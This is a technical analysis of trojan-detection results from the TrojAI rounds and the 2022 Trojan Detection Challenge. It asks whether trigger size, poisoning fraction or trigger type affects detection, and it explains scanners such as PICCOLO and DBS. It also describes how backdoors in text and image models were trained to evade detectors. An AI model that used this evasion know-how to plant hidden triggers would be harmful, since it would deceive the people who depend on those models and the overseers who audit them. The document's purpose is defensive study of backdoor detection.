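Round 10 tested object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label them. In the pooled results, trojans with larger triggers were detected less often, the opposite of what is usually expected for cracks. Trojan detectors were right on 89.35% of trojaned models whose maximum trigger size was below 0.06 of the foreground object, and on 78.1% of those at or above it. The final report's prose contradicts the table of these results by listing bigger triggers among the things that make detection easier, and it gives no numbers to support that claim.

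Those numbers are based on few models. The table gives 770 and 4,269 as model counts, but the round had only 144 models, and 70 detectors examined nearly all of them. The counts must therefore be pairs of one model and one detector. Dividing by 70 gives about 11 models with small triggers and 61 with larger ones. The total of 72 is half of 144, which fits NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the record for a Round 10 training set of the same size in which half the models had trojans.

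The same calculation works for other rows of the table:

| Trojaned models in Round 10 | Pairs | Models (pairs ÷ 70) | Detectors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger below 0.06 of the object | 770 | 11 | 89.4% |
| Trigger 0.06 or more | 4,269 | 61 | 78.1% |
| At most two trigger insertions | 3,289 | 47 | 76.7% |
| Three or more insertions | 1,750 | 25 | 85.6% |
| Trigger causes a wrong label | 2,519 | 36 | 66.7% |
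| Trigger has another effect (calculated) | 2,520 | 36 | 92.9% |

Reese and colleagues give errors of ±2.18 points for small triggers and ±1.24 for larger ones. These match 95% confidence intervals that count every pair as an independent observation:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8935 \times 0.1065}{770}} = 0.0218$$

The 70 detectors' results on a given model are not independent evidence about trigger size. If the model is easy for some other reason, most of the detectors will be right. Many of the detectors were also successive submissions from the same few teams. If all 70 always agreed, the effective sample would be 11 and 61 models, and the errors would be about ±18 and ±10 points.

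The truth lies somewhere between. For $m$ models and $k$ detectors, a standard correction for such clustered data gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two detectors' results on the same model. With $k = 70$, a correlation of only 0.28 would make the margin of error on the difference as large as the 11-point difference itself. The cut-off of 0.06 also seems to have come from the results, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate a gap. Round 10 therefore gives weak evidence that larger triggers were harder to detect, and none that they were easier.

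Detection accuracy varied more with the trojan's effect than with the trigger's area. Detectors were right on 67% of the models whose trigger caused a wrong label and on about 93% of the other trojaned models. If only one or two of the 11 models with small triggers had a trigger that caused a wrong label, this difference alone could explain the accuracy gap between trigger sizes. Accuracy also varied more with training length than with trigger size. Across clean and trojaned models together, it was 94% for models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% for the rest. The Shapley sensitivity was 0.143 for epochs and 0.029 for trigger size.

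Round 13 used several image collections and more complicated triggers. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, a trigger might work only with the right shape, colour or texture, or only on one part of an object. Two patches of the same size, shape and colour could therefore produce different wrong labels depending on where they were placed. The test team also placed "spurious" triggers, which had no effect, in both clean and trojaned models.

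Only Purdue's team met the usual standard in this round. Its ten detectors had an average AUC of 0.90, and their accuracy changed by no more than 2% with any trigger setting except the semantic label. The likely reason is how Purdue's scanner, ODSCAN, detects trojans. According to Reese and colleagues, it searches for a polygon near an object that changes the object's label, starting with all the boxes the network proposes and then concentrating on those that respond most strongly. ODSCAN judges the polygon by how often it changes the label and how confident the network is, not by whether it is unusually small.

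Trigger success rate alone does not reliably separate trojaned object detectors from clean ones. Clean detectors have natural triggers that work on more than half of images, while the triggers ODSCAN recovers from trojaned detectors often work on only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also uses the network's confidence. On 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification.

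To study weaker detectors, the analysts relaxed the standard and added three from ICSI and two from SRI, with average AUCs of 0.72 and 0.76. These were more sensitive to trigger area, especially when the minimum area was small. Reese and colleagues interpret small minimum areas as a setting where the two teams struggled. If so, small triggers were harder for their detectors to find, just as small cracks are harder for an inspector to find. That would contradict the Round 10 table, but the evidence comes from five mediocre detectors and a partial-dependence plot, which does not show the direction of the effect.

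Some trojans respond only to triggers of about the right size. In preliminary experiments on Round 3 models, Zhang and colleagues started from the attacker's own trigger and changed one property at a time. The trigger's success rate stayed at 100% when they moved it and between 80% and 100% when they changed its shape. Changing either its size or its colour could take the rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. A scanner that tries only small patches could therefore miss a trojan with a large trigger. This affects which sizes a scanner should try, but it does not mean that large triggers are harder to find once the scanner tries the right sizes.

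### Trigger area and the share of poisoned images

A trigger has both an area and a trigger fraction, the share of training images that carry it. NIST's page for Round 1 calls both "trigger strength", so they are easy to confuse. An attacker could put a tiny sticker on half the images of a class, or a sticker covering a quarter of the picture on one image in a hundred. The fraction affects how many examples of the trigger the network trains on, while the area affects the input in each example.

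In Round 4, the analysts studied ten detectors from Purdue and four from SRI. Trigger fraction shifted accuracy by an average of 8.4%, more than almost any other setting, while the network's architecture shifted it by 0.5%. The final report contradicts itself about the direction of this effect. Its discussion of the plot states that detection becomes harder as more images carry the trigger, but its conclusion for the round lists lower trigger fractions among the features that made trojans hard to detect.

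An earlier experiment supports the conclusion rather than the discussion. Sikka and colleagues split Round 2's trojaned models by trigger fraction, the share of training data carrying the trigger, and tested their own detector on each group. Its AUC was 0.78 for models with a trigger fraction of at least 29% and 0.62 for the rest. They suggest that more poisoned data leaves a clearer shortcut in the network. However, they tested only one detector on a different round, so the result does not establish what happened in Round 4.

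The discussion also describes a single trigger with a high fraction as a "small, consistent" perturbation that is harder to detect than a less frequent or larger one. This comparison is based on the number of triggers and the fraction, not on trigger area, for which the Round 4 results give no sensitivity figure.

A trojan's effectiveness predicts how hard it is to detect no more consistently than its fraction does. For object detectors, the analysts measured effectiveness by mean average precision, which scores both the boxes and their labels. A high score on triggered images means that the network gives the attacker's intended answer. Trojans with low scores were harder to detect in Round 10 (75% accuracy, against 88% for those with high scores), but those with high scores were harder to detect in Round 13 (72% against 91%). Reese and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because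 the analysts used validation images in Round 10 and test images in Round 13.

### Patches and filters

Colour filters usually cover more of the image than other triggers in TrojAI. They were harder to detect than polygons in some tests and easier in others, so covering more of the image did not consistently make a trigger harder to detect.

In Round 2, Sikka and colleagues' detector was less accurate on filter triggers (AUC 0.65) than on polygon triggers (AUC 0.83). The detector uses clean images to find the neurons that would contribute most to a wrong label, turns those neurons up one after another, and records how fast the network's accuracy falls. A trojaned network's accuracy tends to collapse after only a few neurons are turned up, because some of them also respond to the trigger. Sikka and colleagues think that a trigger confined to one spot, such as a polygon, depends on neurons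 that are easier to identify.

The number of source classes made an even larger difference. The same detector had an AUC of 0.55 when a trigger worked on one class, 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.95 when it worked on all. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that acts as a trigger, also struggles with class-conditional triggers. This detector does no such search, so the difficulty is not limited to methods that use recovered norms.

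On Round 3, Zhang and colleagues detected polygon and filter triggers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 in two tests of 75 trojaned and 75 clean models each. For the filters, however, they had a list of the five that the test team might have used and tried each one on clean images, and someone inspecting a stranger's network would not have that list.

Round 11 reversed the Round 2 result. Across 96 detectors from six teams, accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned models without filter triggers than on those with them. Filters covering part of the image were also harder to detect than filters covering all of it. Reese and colleagues conclude that an attacker who transforms the entire image may be easier to catch than one who makes a subtle local change.

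The mix of detectors in the pool probably explains some of the reversal. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results lists only SRI for Round 11, with an AUC of 0.86. SRI supplied only two of the 96 detectors, while ICSI supplied 18. A detector that examines weights does not have to reproduce a filter with a patch. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes one such method, which checks whether the weights for one class stand out from the rest and needs no images. The paper reports high accuracy on TrojAI's filter triggers as well as its polygons. For such a method, the number of pixels a trigger changes matters only if it affects what the network learns.

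In Round 11, detectors' accuracy also differed by number of classes, at 76.2% on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 86.9% on networks with more. This fits the weakness of Neural Cleanse's index when there are few labels, a weakness that an outlier test on weights would share. But the stated errors again treat pairs as independent, and they imply that only about 29 networks had fewer than 15 classes. In Round 4, Purdue's detectors were more sensitive when there were few classes, while SRI's were more sensitive when there were many.

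Other trigger settings, including the number of triggers, changed accuracy by no more than 2% in Round 11. Network architecture made a large difference for some teams. One team's detectors were right on 95% of ResNet-50 networks but only 67% of MobileNet v2 networks. For those detectors, the architecture was a better indicator of the chance of a mistake than the trigger's exact configuration.

### Adversarial training and the number of triggers

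A separate team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for settings that might cause detectors to succeed or fail. It used Tetrad, a program that searches for causal links by testing which variables remain associated after accounting for others, and that can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause. According to Reese and colleagues, the team combined each contestant's best submission into an ensemble and gave Tetrad the scores along with the settings of the trojaned models. The team ruled out any causal link from a detector's score to a model's settings, since the models existed before they were scored.

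In Round 4 and in a text round, Tetrad linked adversarial training to the best detector's scores, but the result for Round 10 was inconclusive. The team had not expected the link, because the test team had added adversarial training for other reasons. The effect in Round 4 looks small and irregular. Trojaned models at the middle of three levels of adversarial training got slightly higher scores than those at the lowest or highest level. If adversarial training simply made trojans harder to find, scores should fall with each higher level.

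Reese and colleagues use a warp attack to suggest how adversarial training could affect recovered norms. The attack's training included perturbed copies of the trigger with correct labels. The network then learned the intended warp more precisely, and Neural Cleanse recovered larger triggers that stood out less. Adversarial training might likewise remove crude shortcuts that a small patch can exploit, but nobody tested this on the TrojAI models.

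Some detectors did worse on the adversarially trained models of Round 3, and one did better. *Odyssey* (2020) describes a detector that did worst on these models, but it had only five clean images per class, too few to find the direction it was looking for. Sikka and colleagues found that the AUC of one version of their own detector fell from 0.76 in Round 2 to 0.66 in Round 3. The AUC of Cassandra, a detector that looks for one small perturbation that fools a network on many images, rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Sikka and colleagues think adversarial training made such a perturbation more likely to set off the trojan. In the sensitivity analysis, adversarial training had almost no effect on accuracy in Rounds 10 and 11.

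In Round 4, the best detector gave higher scores to trojaned models with two triggers than to those with one, so it was more likely to detect the two-trigger models. The decision trees show the same pattern, with a shift of 8.1% for Purdue's detectors on models with a single trigger, though they cover many of the same models and detectors. One likely reason is that a scanner such as K-Arm needs to find only one working trigger, so a second gives it another chance. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, can do worse as the number of trojaned labels grows.

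## TrojAI text and malware rounds: trigger length and number of altered features

An image trigger can shrink smoothly because a pixel can change by any amount, whereas a sentence either contains a word or does not. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An inspector could use an L2 norm to measure the distance between two embeddings, but that distance would not show how much text an attacker had to add.

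Text trigger size can instead be measured by counting, as the L0 norm counts changed pixels, but the result depends on the unit. One trigger from TrojAI's Round 6 was "immensity", which is one word, three tokens (im, men and sity) or nine characters. TrojAI sorted its text triggers more coarsely, into characters, words and phrases. Round 6 phrases were strings of random words, such as "needfully innumerably mostly irregardless fast", while Round 5 used meaningful phrases and sentences, some of more than 30 words. Length is also a poor guide to whether readers will notice a trigger. Reese and colleagues note that readers are more likely to notice random words, whereas a common phrase can pass unnoticed but may set off the trojan by accident.

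Neural Cleanse and its successors can start with a large trigger and shrink it. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) explains why this fails for text. A long enough string of words can push every sentence towards one label even in a clean model, so a search that starts large finds false triggers in clean models too. Phrase length also has no gradient for an optimiser to follow. Finally, a model may represent a meaningful sentence in a way that a search over its separate words is unlikely to find.

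### PICCOLO: likely words instead of the whole trigger

PICCOLO, a scanner from Purdue's team, looks for a few words that probably belong to the trigger. It inserts an unknown word into clean sentences and represents it by a vector $x$, which has one value for each of about 7,000 common words. Each value is the probability that the unknown word is that one. Two fixed matrices turn the vector into embeddings:

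$$e = x\, M_{w2t}\, M_{t2e}$$

The first matrix lists the tokens of each word and the second lists the embedding of each token. If $x$ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the result is the embedding of a real word. If several values are above 0, the result is a weighted average of word embeddings, which an optimiser can adjust gradually.

PICCOLO searches by whole word, which keeps a word's tokens together. GBDA, a method for making adversarial text that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, adjusts each token separately. On the model whose trigger was "immensity", GBDA found the tokens "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on 70% of sentences, while the real trigger worked on all of them. PICCOLO raises or lowers "im", "men" and "sity" together, and it recovered the word. When Liu and colleagues made PICCOLO search by token instead, its accuracy on Round 6's test models fell from 91%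 to 82%.

PICCOLO searches for two unknown words and keeps the 10 or 20 most likely candidates for each, depending on the model. It reports a trojan if any candidate, or any pair, flips more than 90% of the sentences. This check often misses long phrases. One Round 6 model had the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it had a high success rate. Three of the words together did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among the candidates.

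PICCOLO therefore also tests how strongly the model reacts to each candidate word. It trains a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the sentence contains the word $w$. The classifier's weights, $\theta_w$, show which parts of the summary record the word's presence. PICCOLO then varies each part of the summary over its usual range and measures how much this changes the model's preference for a label $\ell$. These measurements form a second list, $I_\ell$, and the score is

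$$d = \theta_w \cdot I_\ell$$

The score is high when the parts of the summary that record the word are also the parts that decide the label. PICCOLO reports a trojan when the score is above 170. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the highest score in one clean model was 119. PICCOLO caught 213 of the 240 trojaned models in Round 6's test set with this test and 145 without it.

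### DBS: ten tokens every time

Purdue's second text scanner, DBS, tries to recover actual tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give the trigger ten positions and let each hold a blend of every token in the vocabulary, which has 30,522 tokens for the language model BERT. The weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

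$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}$$

where the optimiser adjusts the scores $w$, and $\lambda$ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 2 their weights are 62% and 38%, but at 0.1 the first token has more than 99.9%. A high temperature makes the search easy, but it often ends on a blend that produces the target label and matches no real text. A low temperature forces the search towards real tokens, but it then gets stuck on tokens that do not work.

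DBS begins with a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss is too high, DBS backtracks by multiplying the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adding random noise to the scores. A high loss indicates a dead end because the attacker's own trigger must have a very small loss at every temperature. Shen and colleagues tested the temperature reduction and the backtracking on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. Without temperature reduction, more than 40% of the alarms were false. Without backtracking, DBS missed 20% to 30% of the trojaned models, compared with 5% to 15% for the full method.

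DBS reports a trojan if the final loss is below a threshold. It does not use the recovered norm, which cannot distinguish clean models from trojaned ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes both scanners as searching for a sequence of masks over the vocabulary, one for each token or word. Every DBS mask sums to 1, so the ten masks sum to 10 for any model.

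PICCOLO and DBS both did well without a measure of size. PICCOLO correctly classified about 87% of the test models in Round 5, 91% in Round 6 and 90% in Round 7, and it led the leaderboard in Rounds 6 and 7. DBS reached 95% in Round 6, 92% in Round 7 and 91% in Round 8. These results do not seem to extend to newer models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, in additional tests on classifiers built from the Qwen3 and Flan-T5 language models, PICCOLO recovered the trigger at most 6 times out of 30. The paper's own method outperformed older ones by an especially large margin on a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously".

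### Detection of characters, words and phrases

Liu and colleagues counted how many trojaned models PICCOLO and GBDA detected for each kind of trigger. The counts exclude clean models, so they can be used to compare kinds of trojan directly.

| Trojaned models caught | Character | Word | Phrase or sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5, PICCOLO | 271 of 283 (96%) | 96 of 116 (83%) | 165 of 241 (68%) |
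| Round 5, GBDA | 213 of 283 (75%) | 61 of 116 (53%) | 99 of 241 (41%) |
| Round 6, PICCOLO | 55 of 59 (93%) | 35 of 39 (90%) | 140 of 166 (84%) |
| Round 6, GBDA | 49 of 59 (83%) | 31 of 39 (79%) | 102 of 166 (61%) |
| Round 7, PICCOLO | 32 of 32 (100%) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 27 of 32 (84%) |

In every row, detection is highest for characters, lower for words and lowest for phrases. For PICCOLO, the difference between words and phrases is clear only in Round 5. In Round 6 it is small enough to be due to chance, and in Round 7 it comes from three models.

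Round 5's phrases were also unusual because they were meaningful and the same ones appeared in many models. Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO missed most of the 19 models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence. That sentence could therefore account for up to a quarter of the 76 phrase trojans that PICCOLO missed.

The sensitivity analysis in TrojAI's final report provides a second test, pooling results from many teams' detectors. In Round 8, on question answering in 2021, detectors were right on 90.87% of models with word triggers and 76.68% of models with phrase triggers. These two groups also contain only trojaned models. They have 975 and 969 model-detector pairs, or about 88 models each with 11 detectors. Even if all 11 detectors always agreed, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, less than the 14-point gap. Round 8 is therefore much better evidence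 on trigger size than Round 10, the object-detection round, where the gap could easily have been due to chance.

However, eight of the 11 detectors came from Purdue, so the gap may mainly reflect how one team searched for triggers. The trigger's position also mattered. A question-answering model receives a question and a passage containing the answer, and detectors were right on only 74% of models with triggers in the passage. Reese and colleagues do not compare words and phrases in the same position, so placement could explain part of the gap.

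Question answering returned in 2023 as Round 15, and this time no trigger setting changed accuracy by more than 2%. The totals imply that detectors still missed about 23% of trojaned models, so easy detection does not explain the small differences. Architecture mattered more, with detectors right on 94% of MobileBERT models but only 74% of Tiny RoBERTa models. Purdue supplied just one of the ten detectors in this round, so the length effect may have vanished because the detectors changed.

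### Clean models in the comparison groups

Most of the final report's text comparisons are between models with one type of trigger and all other models, which often include clean ones. These comparisons confound the type of trigger with the presence of a trojan. In Round 6, for example, detectors were right on 92% of models without a trigger and 85% of models with one, so adding clean models to a group would raise detection accuracy for that group even if its trojans were no easier to find.

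The clearest case is Round 7, whose models performed entity recognition, labelling the words in a sentence that name people, places and so on. Detectors were right on 47.14% of models with one type of single-word trigger, against 90.03% of all other models. The two groups have 768 and 5,374 pairs, or 6,142 in total. The same table also divides models by their accuracy on triggered text, which applies only to trojaned models, and those rows add up to 3,071 pairs. The remaining 3,071 pairs must involve clean models, so more than half of the "all other" group is clean.

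The rows for accuracy on triggered text also show that detectors were right on 76.8% of all trojaned pairs. Removing the single-word type leaves the accuracy on the other trojaned models:

$$\frac{3{,}071 \times 0.768 - 768 \times 0.471}{3{,}071 - 768} = 0.867$$

The same correction works for other trigger types in Round 7 and for Round 9, which mixed several language tasks. About 5,246 of Round 9's 10,264 pairs were clean models.

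| Trigger type | Right on this type | Right on all other models | Right on other trojaned models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 7, single word | 47.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Round 7, character | 78.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Round 7, local | 74.0% | 88.2% | 79.5% |
| Round 9, entity-recognition phrase | 32.1% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Round 9, sentiment phrase | 65.6% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

Reese and colleagues list character triggers among the harder ones to detect, but after the correction, detectors did slightly better on them than on the other trojans. For local triggers, which work only beside the word whose label they change, the correction shrinks the gap from 14 points to about 5.

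The single-word result still holds, and it contradicts the idea that longer triggers are harder to find. Detectors correctly classified about 91% of the trojaned models that had neither a single-word trigger of this type nor a character trigger, a group that includes all the phrase triggers. However, one team, PL-GIFT, supplied 14 of the 16 detectors. PICCOLO detected 30 of the 32 models with word triggers in this round's training set, so the weakness on single words is probably specific to PL-GIFT's detectors.

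Round 9 suggests the opposite. Its 32.13% accuracy for entity-recognition phrases is the lowest for any trigger type in the text rounds, and clean models do not explain it. However, the figure comes from only 414 model-detector pairs, or about 17 models across 25 detectors. Task type alone had little effect in this round, which suggests that the phrases contributed to the difficulty. But Reese and colleagues give no separate figure for single words in entity recognition, so the effect of length there is uncertain. They also found that most other trigger settings made no difference.

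Longer triggers were not consistently harder to detect in the text rounds. Phrases were harder to detect than single words for Purdue's scanners and in parts of Round 9. Single words were harder in Round 7, and length made no measurable difference in Round 15.

### What changes along with length

A longer phrase gives an attacker more chances to include a word outside the scanner's dictionary. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 80 models on triggers drawn from a 14,000-word dictionary but missing from PICCOLO's usual 7,000 words. PICCOLO detected 60% of the word triggers and 55% of the phrases with its usual dictionary, and 85% and 80% with the larger one. Adding the missing words improved detection by 25 points, while words and phrases differed by only 5, so a rare single word can be harder to find than a phrase of common ones.

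The length of the implanted trigger is only an upper limit on how much text a scanner has to find. If two words from a seven-word trigger are enough to set off the trojan, a scanner can find those two and ignore the rest. Similarly, implanting a strong chessboard pattern in images can leave a network responsive to a much fainter one. An attack called SOS trains the model to respond only to the complete trigger by adding training sentences that contain only part of the phrase and keep their correct labels. DBS still correctly classified 87.5% of the models in Shen and colleagues' SOS test, but the losses of clean and trojaned models were much closer together than for two other attacks.

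The other two attacks, Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, have no fixed trigger length. Hidden Killer rewrites sentences to give them a particular grammatical structure, and Combination Lock replaces words with chosen synonyms. DBS classified 95% and 100% of the models correctly, and PICCOLO classified at least 90% correctly for both attacks. Liu and colleagues found that the rewriting leaves traces that a word search can detect. In one Hidden Killer dataset, the phrase "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean samples and 120 times in the poisoned ones, so a model can learn to respond to those two words instead of the sentence structure.

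The amount of poisoned training data also varied between models. In Round 8, detectors correctly classified 78% of models with at least 3,108 poisoned training examples and 88% of those with fewer. Reese and colleagues do not report accuracy for combinations of trigger length and amount of poisoned data, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

### Malware: altered features and inserted bytes

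TrojAI's malware rounds used classifiers whose input was either a list of measurements taken from a file or the file's raw bytes. The PDF classifiers in Round 12 used 135 features, including the number of pages and the number of JavaScript objects. An L1 or L2 norm would combine changes in these different quantities, so the result would depend on how the inspector scaled each feature. Counting the altered features avoids this problem.

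To build a trigger, the test team ranked the features by their importance to a clean model and chose between 3 and 30 of the highest-ranked ones. They set these features to values that were especially common or rare in the data. They added the trigger to harmless files, kept the correct labels, and discarded any altered feature list that no longer corresponded to a valid PDF. A model trained on these files could learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, so an attacker could add the trigger to malware to avoid detection.

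Detectors were right on 92.12% of trojaned models with triggers of fewer than 14 features and 87.31% of those with larger triggers. These rates are based on 2,400 and 4,800 detector-model pairs, but the pairs come from 120 detectors examining just 20 and 40 models. With the Round 10 correction for clustered results, a correlation of about 0.09 between detectors on the same model would make the margin of error as large as the gap of nearly 5 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger triggers were harder to detect.

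Other differences between the models could also explain the gap. Accuracy was 84% on networks with ReLU activation and 93% on the rest, so an uneven mix of networks could create a gap of this size. The team also chose features by importance. A three-feature trigger uses only the most important ones, while a 30-feature trigger includes many lesser ones, so the average importance of the features falls as the trigger grows. Larger triggers may also have worked more often, and detectors did worse on models with low accuracy on triggered files, where the trojan was presumably more effective.

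The Android classifiers in Round 17 are a better test of whether the pattern is general. Their features are all yes-or-no facts, such as whether an app requests permission to send text messages, so the L0 and L1 norms of a change are equal. The test team altered only permissions and hardware components, which an attacker can easily add to an app's manifest file. The 20 detectors had an average AUC of 0.95, and the number of altered features changed their accuracy by no more than 2%. The lack of an effect is informative because the detectors worked well, although the round had only 120 models.

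Round 19, on network traffic from infected computers, had too few models to test the effect of trigger size. Each model read the first 784 bytes of a network session as a 28 by 28 greyscale image. The trigger could change only bytes in the message, because altering the headers could make the traffic invalid. In their results, Reese and colleagues list trigger size among the settings with too much uncertainty to judge, yet they conclude that no trigger setting mattered. Only three detectors met even a relaxed standard, and their average AUC was 0.81.

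The Windows classifiers in Round 22 identified which packer (a tool that compresses or disguises programs) had produced a piece of malware. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file, and its length had no measurable effect on detection. This is weak evidence about trigger size because the five detectors performed poorly, with an average AUC of 0.72. Judging by the row totals, they correctly classified 83% of trojaned models but only 28% of clean ones, so they labeled most clean models as trojaned too.

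## The Trojan Detection Challenge: small patches, blended patterns and hard-to-detect trojans

In most of the tests so far, the people who planted the trojans did little to hide them from detectors. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, used trojans that its organisers had trained to be hard to detect. The competition aimed to find out whether attackers or defenders have the advantage (Trojan Detection Challenge home page, 2022). Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023) that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

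The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four image collections: the MNIST digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the GTSRB traffic signs.

| Task | Networks | What contestants had to find | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half trojaned | Whether the network has a trojan | AUC |
| Target-label prediction | 2,000, all trojaned | The attacker's chosen label | Accuracy |
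| Trigger synthesis | 2,000, all with patch triggers | The trigger's place and shape | Overlap (IoU) |
| Final round | 1,000 digit networks, half trojaned | Whether the network has a trojan | AUC |

In another track, contestants planted their own trojans and tried to evade a set of detectors. For the first three tasks, they could train detectors on the labelled networks the organisers supplied but could not train extra networks.

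IoU, or intersection over union, compares the predicted mask $A$ with the true one $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true masks is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. If the trigger is a square of 6 by 6 pixels and a contestant predicts a square of the same size two pixels too far right and two too low, the squares share 16 pixels and together cover 56, so the IoU is 0.29.

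### Random patches and blended patterns

Half of the trojaned networks in the detection task had patch triggers and half had blended triggers. Each patch was a rectangle with its own size and position, and the organisers made each pixel black or white with equal probability. For trigger synthesis, they randomised each colour channel separately, which gave coloured patches. A blended trigger was a random pattern mixed into the whole image, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both kinds were universal triggers with a randomly chosen target label.

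Random patterns avoid a complication in TrojAI's traffic signs, where a patch could work partly because it resembled the target class. Trigger area varied only among the patches, because every blended trigger changed essentially the whole image. Comparing patches with blended patterns would therefore mix the effect of area with the effects of opacity and of how the trigger combines with the image.

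### Networks that respond only to the exact trigger

The organisers made the trojans harder to detect by changing how they trained the networks. They started each trojaned network from the weights of a clean one and penalised it for differing from the clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on images with the wrong trigger, a property they call specificity.

The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page describes a simple detector that works on trojans without this property. It applies random triggers to clean images, averages the network's predicted probabilities into one value $\bar{p}_k$ for each label $k$, and computes the entropy:

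$$H = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k$$

If a ten-class network spreads its answers evenly, the entropy is 2.30. If random triggers activate a trojan half the time, the target label's average rises to 0.55, the other nine fall to 0.05 each, and the entropy drops to 1.68. Low entropy therefore suggests a trojan. If random triggers don't activate the trojan, the entropy barely drops, and this detector has little evidence of it.

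Specificity also weakens the link between the recovered norm and the implanted size. If only the exact trigger works, the rough copies that usually guide a gradient search have little effect, and the search may find an unrelated natural trigger instead. The size of that trigger depends on the network's ordinary weaknesses, so networks with implanted patches of 9 and 100 pixels could have similar recovered norms.

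### Detecting a trojan and recovering its mask

Mazeika and colleagues ran the existing detectors Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD as baselines. MNTD learns a set of artificial inputs, feeds them to a network and trains a small classifier on the outputs. The table gives the baselines' scores and those of the top three teams in each task. A dash means a team was not in the top three or the organisers did not run the baseline.

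| Team or baseline | Detection (AUC) | Target label (accuracy) | Trigger mask (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | 0.9998 | 95.5% | 0.111 |
| QCRI | 0.9996 | – | – |
| HRI | 0.995 | 98.6% | 0.284 |
| PurdueRutgers | – | 96.2% | 0.281 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 55.7% | 0.066 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 41.6% | – |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 28.6% | 0.055 |

The best teams detected nearly every trojan but recovered the masks poorly. Exness, the top team in detection, produced masks with an average IoU of only 0.111. The tasks used different networks, and only the detection and label tasks included blended triggers, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the lack of blended triggers should have made trigger synthesis easier, because no compact mask can describe them.

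Neural Cleanse found the target label 56% of the time, whereas random guessing would find it about 6% of the time, given the number of classes in each collection. Its masks barely overlapped the attacker's patches, so a recovered trigger can help identify the target label without accurately reconstructing the patch.

Exness, which won the detection task, trained simple regression models on simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer. This method does not require knowing the trigger, and it worked well on the digits and on both CIFAR collections. Most winning entries used different methods for different collections, and HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion in part of their work.

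PurdueRutgers combined K-Arm with a search method that Tao and colleagues developed to find smaller triggers. The combined method's IoU was more than four times that of Neural Cleanse, so a better search recovers more of the implanted patch. Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect IoU may be unattainable if training accidentally creates several working triggers. They expected specificity to limit this problem, but specificity may also have made the attacker's trigger harder to find.

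IoU depends on a mask's position as well as its size, so it does not measure how well the teams recovered a trigger's size. A mask of exactly the right area scores 0 if it misses the trigger entirely, and a mask that covers the trigger but has twice its area scores 0.5. The organisers did not publish the error in area, so the low scores could come mainly from misplaced masks or from masks of the wrong size.

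### What the pooled scores hide

The organisers published no results by patch size, and none for patches and blended triggers separately, whereas the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* breaks down many results by trigger type. Because AUC is an average over all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and the detection task had equal numbers of the two trigger types, the pooled score is

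$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{patch}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{blended}}$$

Neural Cleanse's 0.737 could therefore come from scoring 0.737 on both trigger types, or equally from scoring 0.95 on patches and 0.52, barely above chance, on blended triggers.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on groups of ten trojaned and ten clean networks. On one dataset, Neural Cleanse caught all ten patch trojans but only five of the ten blended ones, with three false alarms in each test. In three other tests on blended triggers, it caught six, ten and two of the ten trojaned networks. The test in which it caught all ten also had seven false alarms, so the blended triggers there were not necessarily easier to detect.

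Patch size can have had almost no effect on the winning detector, at least over the range of sizes that the organisers used. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs, and a pooled AUC of 0.9998 means that Exness ranked only about 50 of them wrongly. Even if all 50 involved the 25 networks with the smallest patches, the AUC for those networks would still be 0.996. Patch size could still have a large effect on Neural Cleanse over the same range. The organisers gave contestants the true masks for the 500 training networks in the trigger-synthesis task, so a researcher could check this by comparing the norms that Neural Cleanse recovers with the areas of the implanted triggers.

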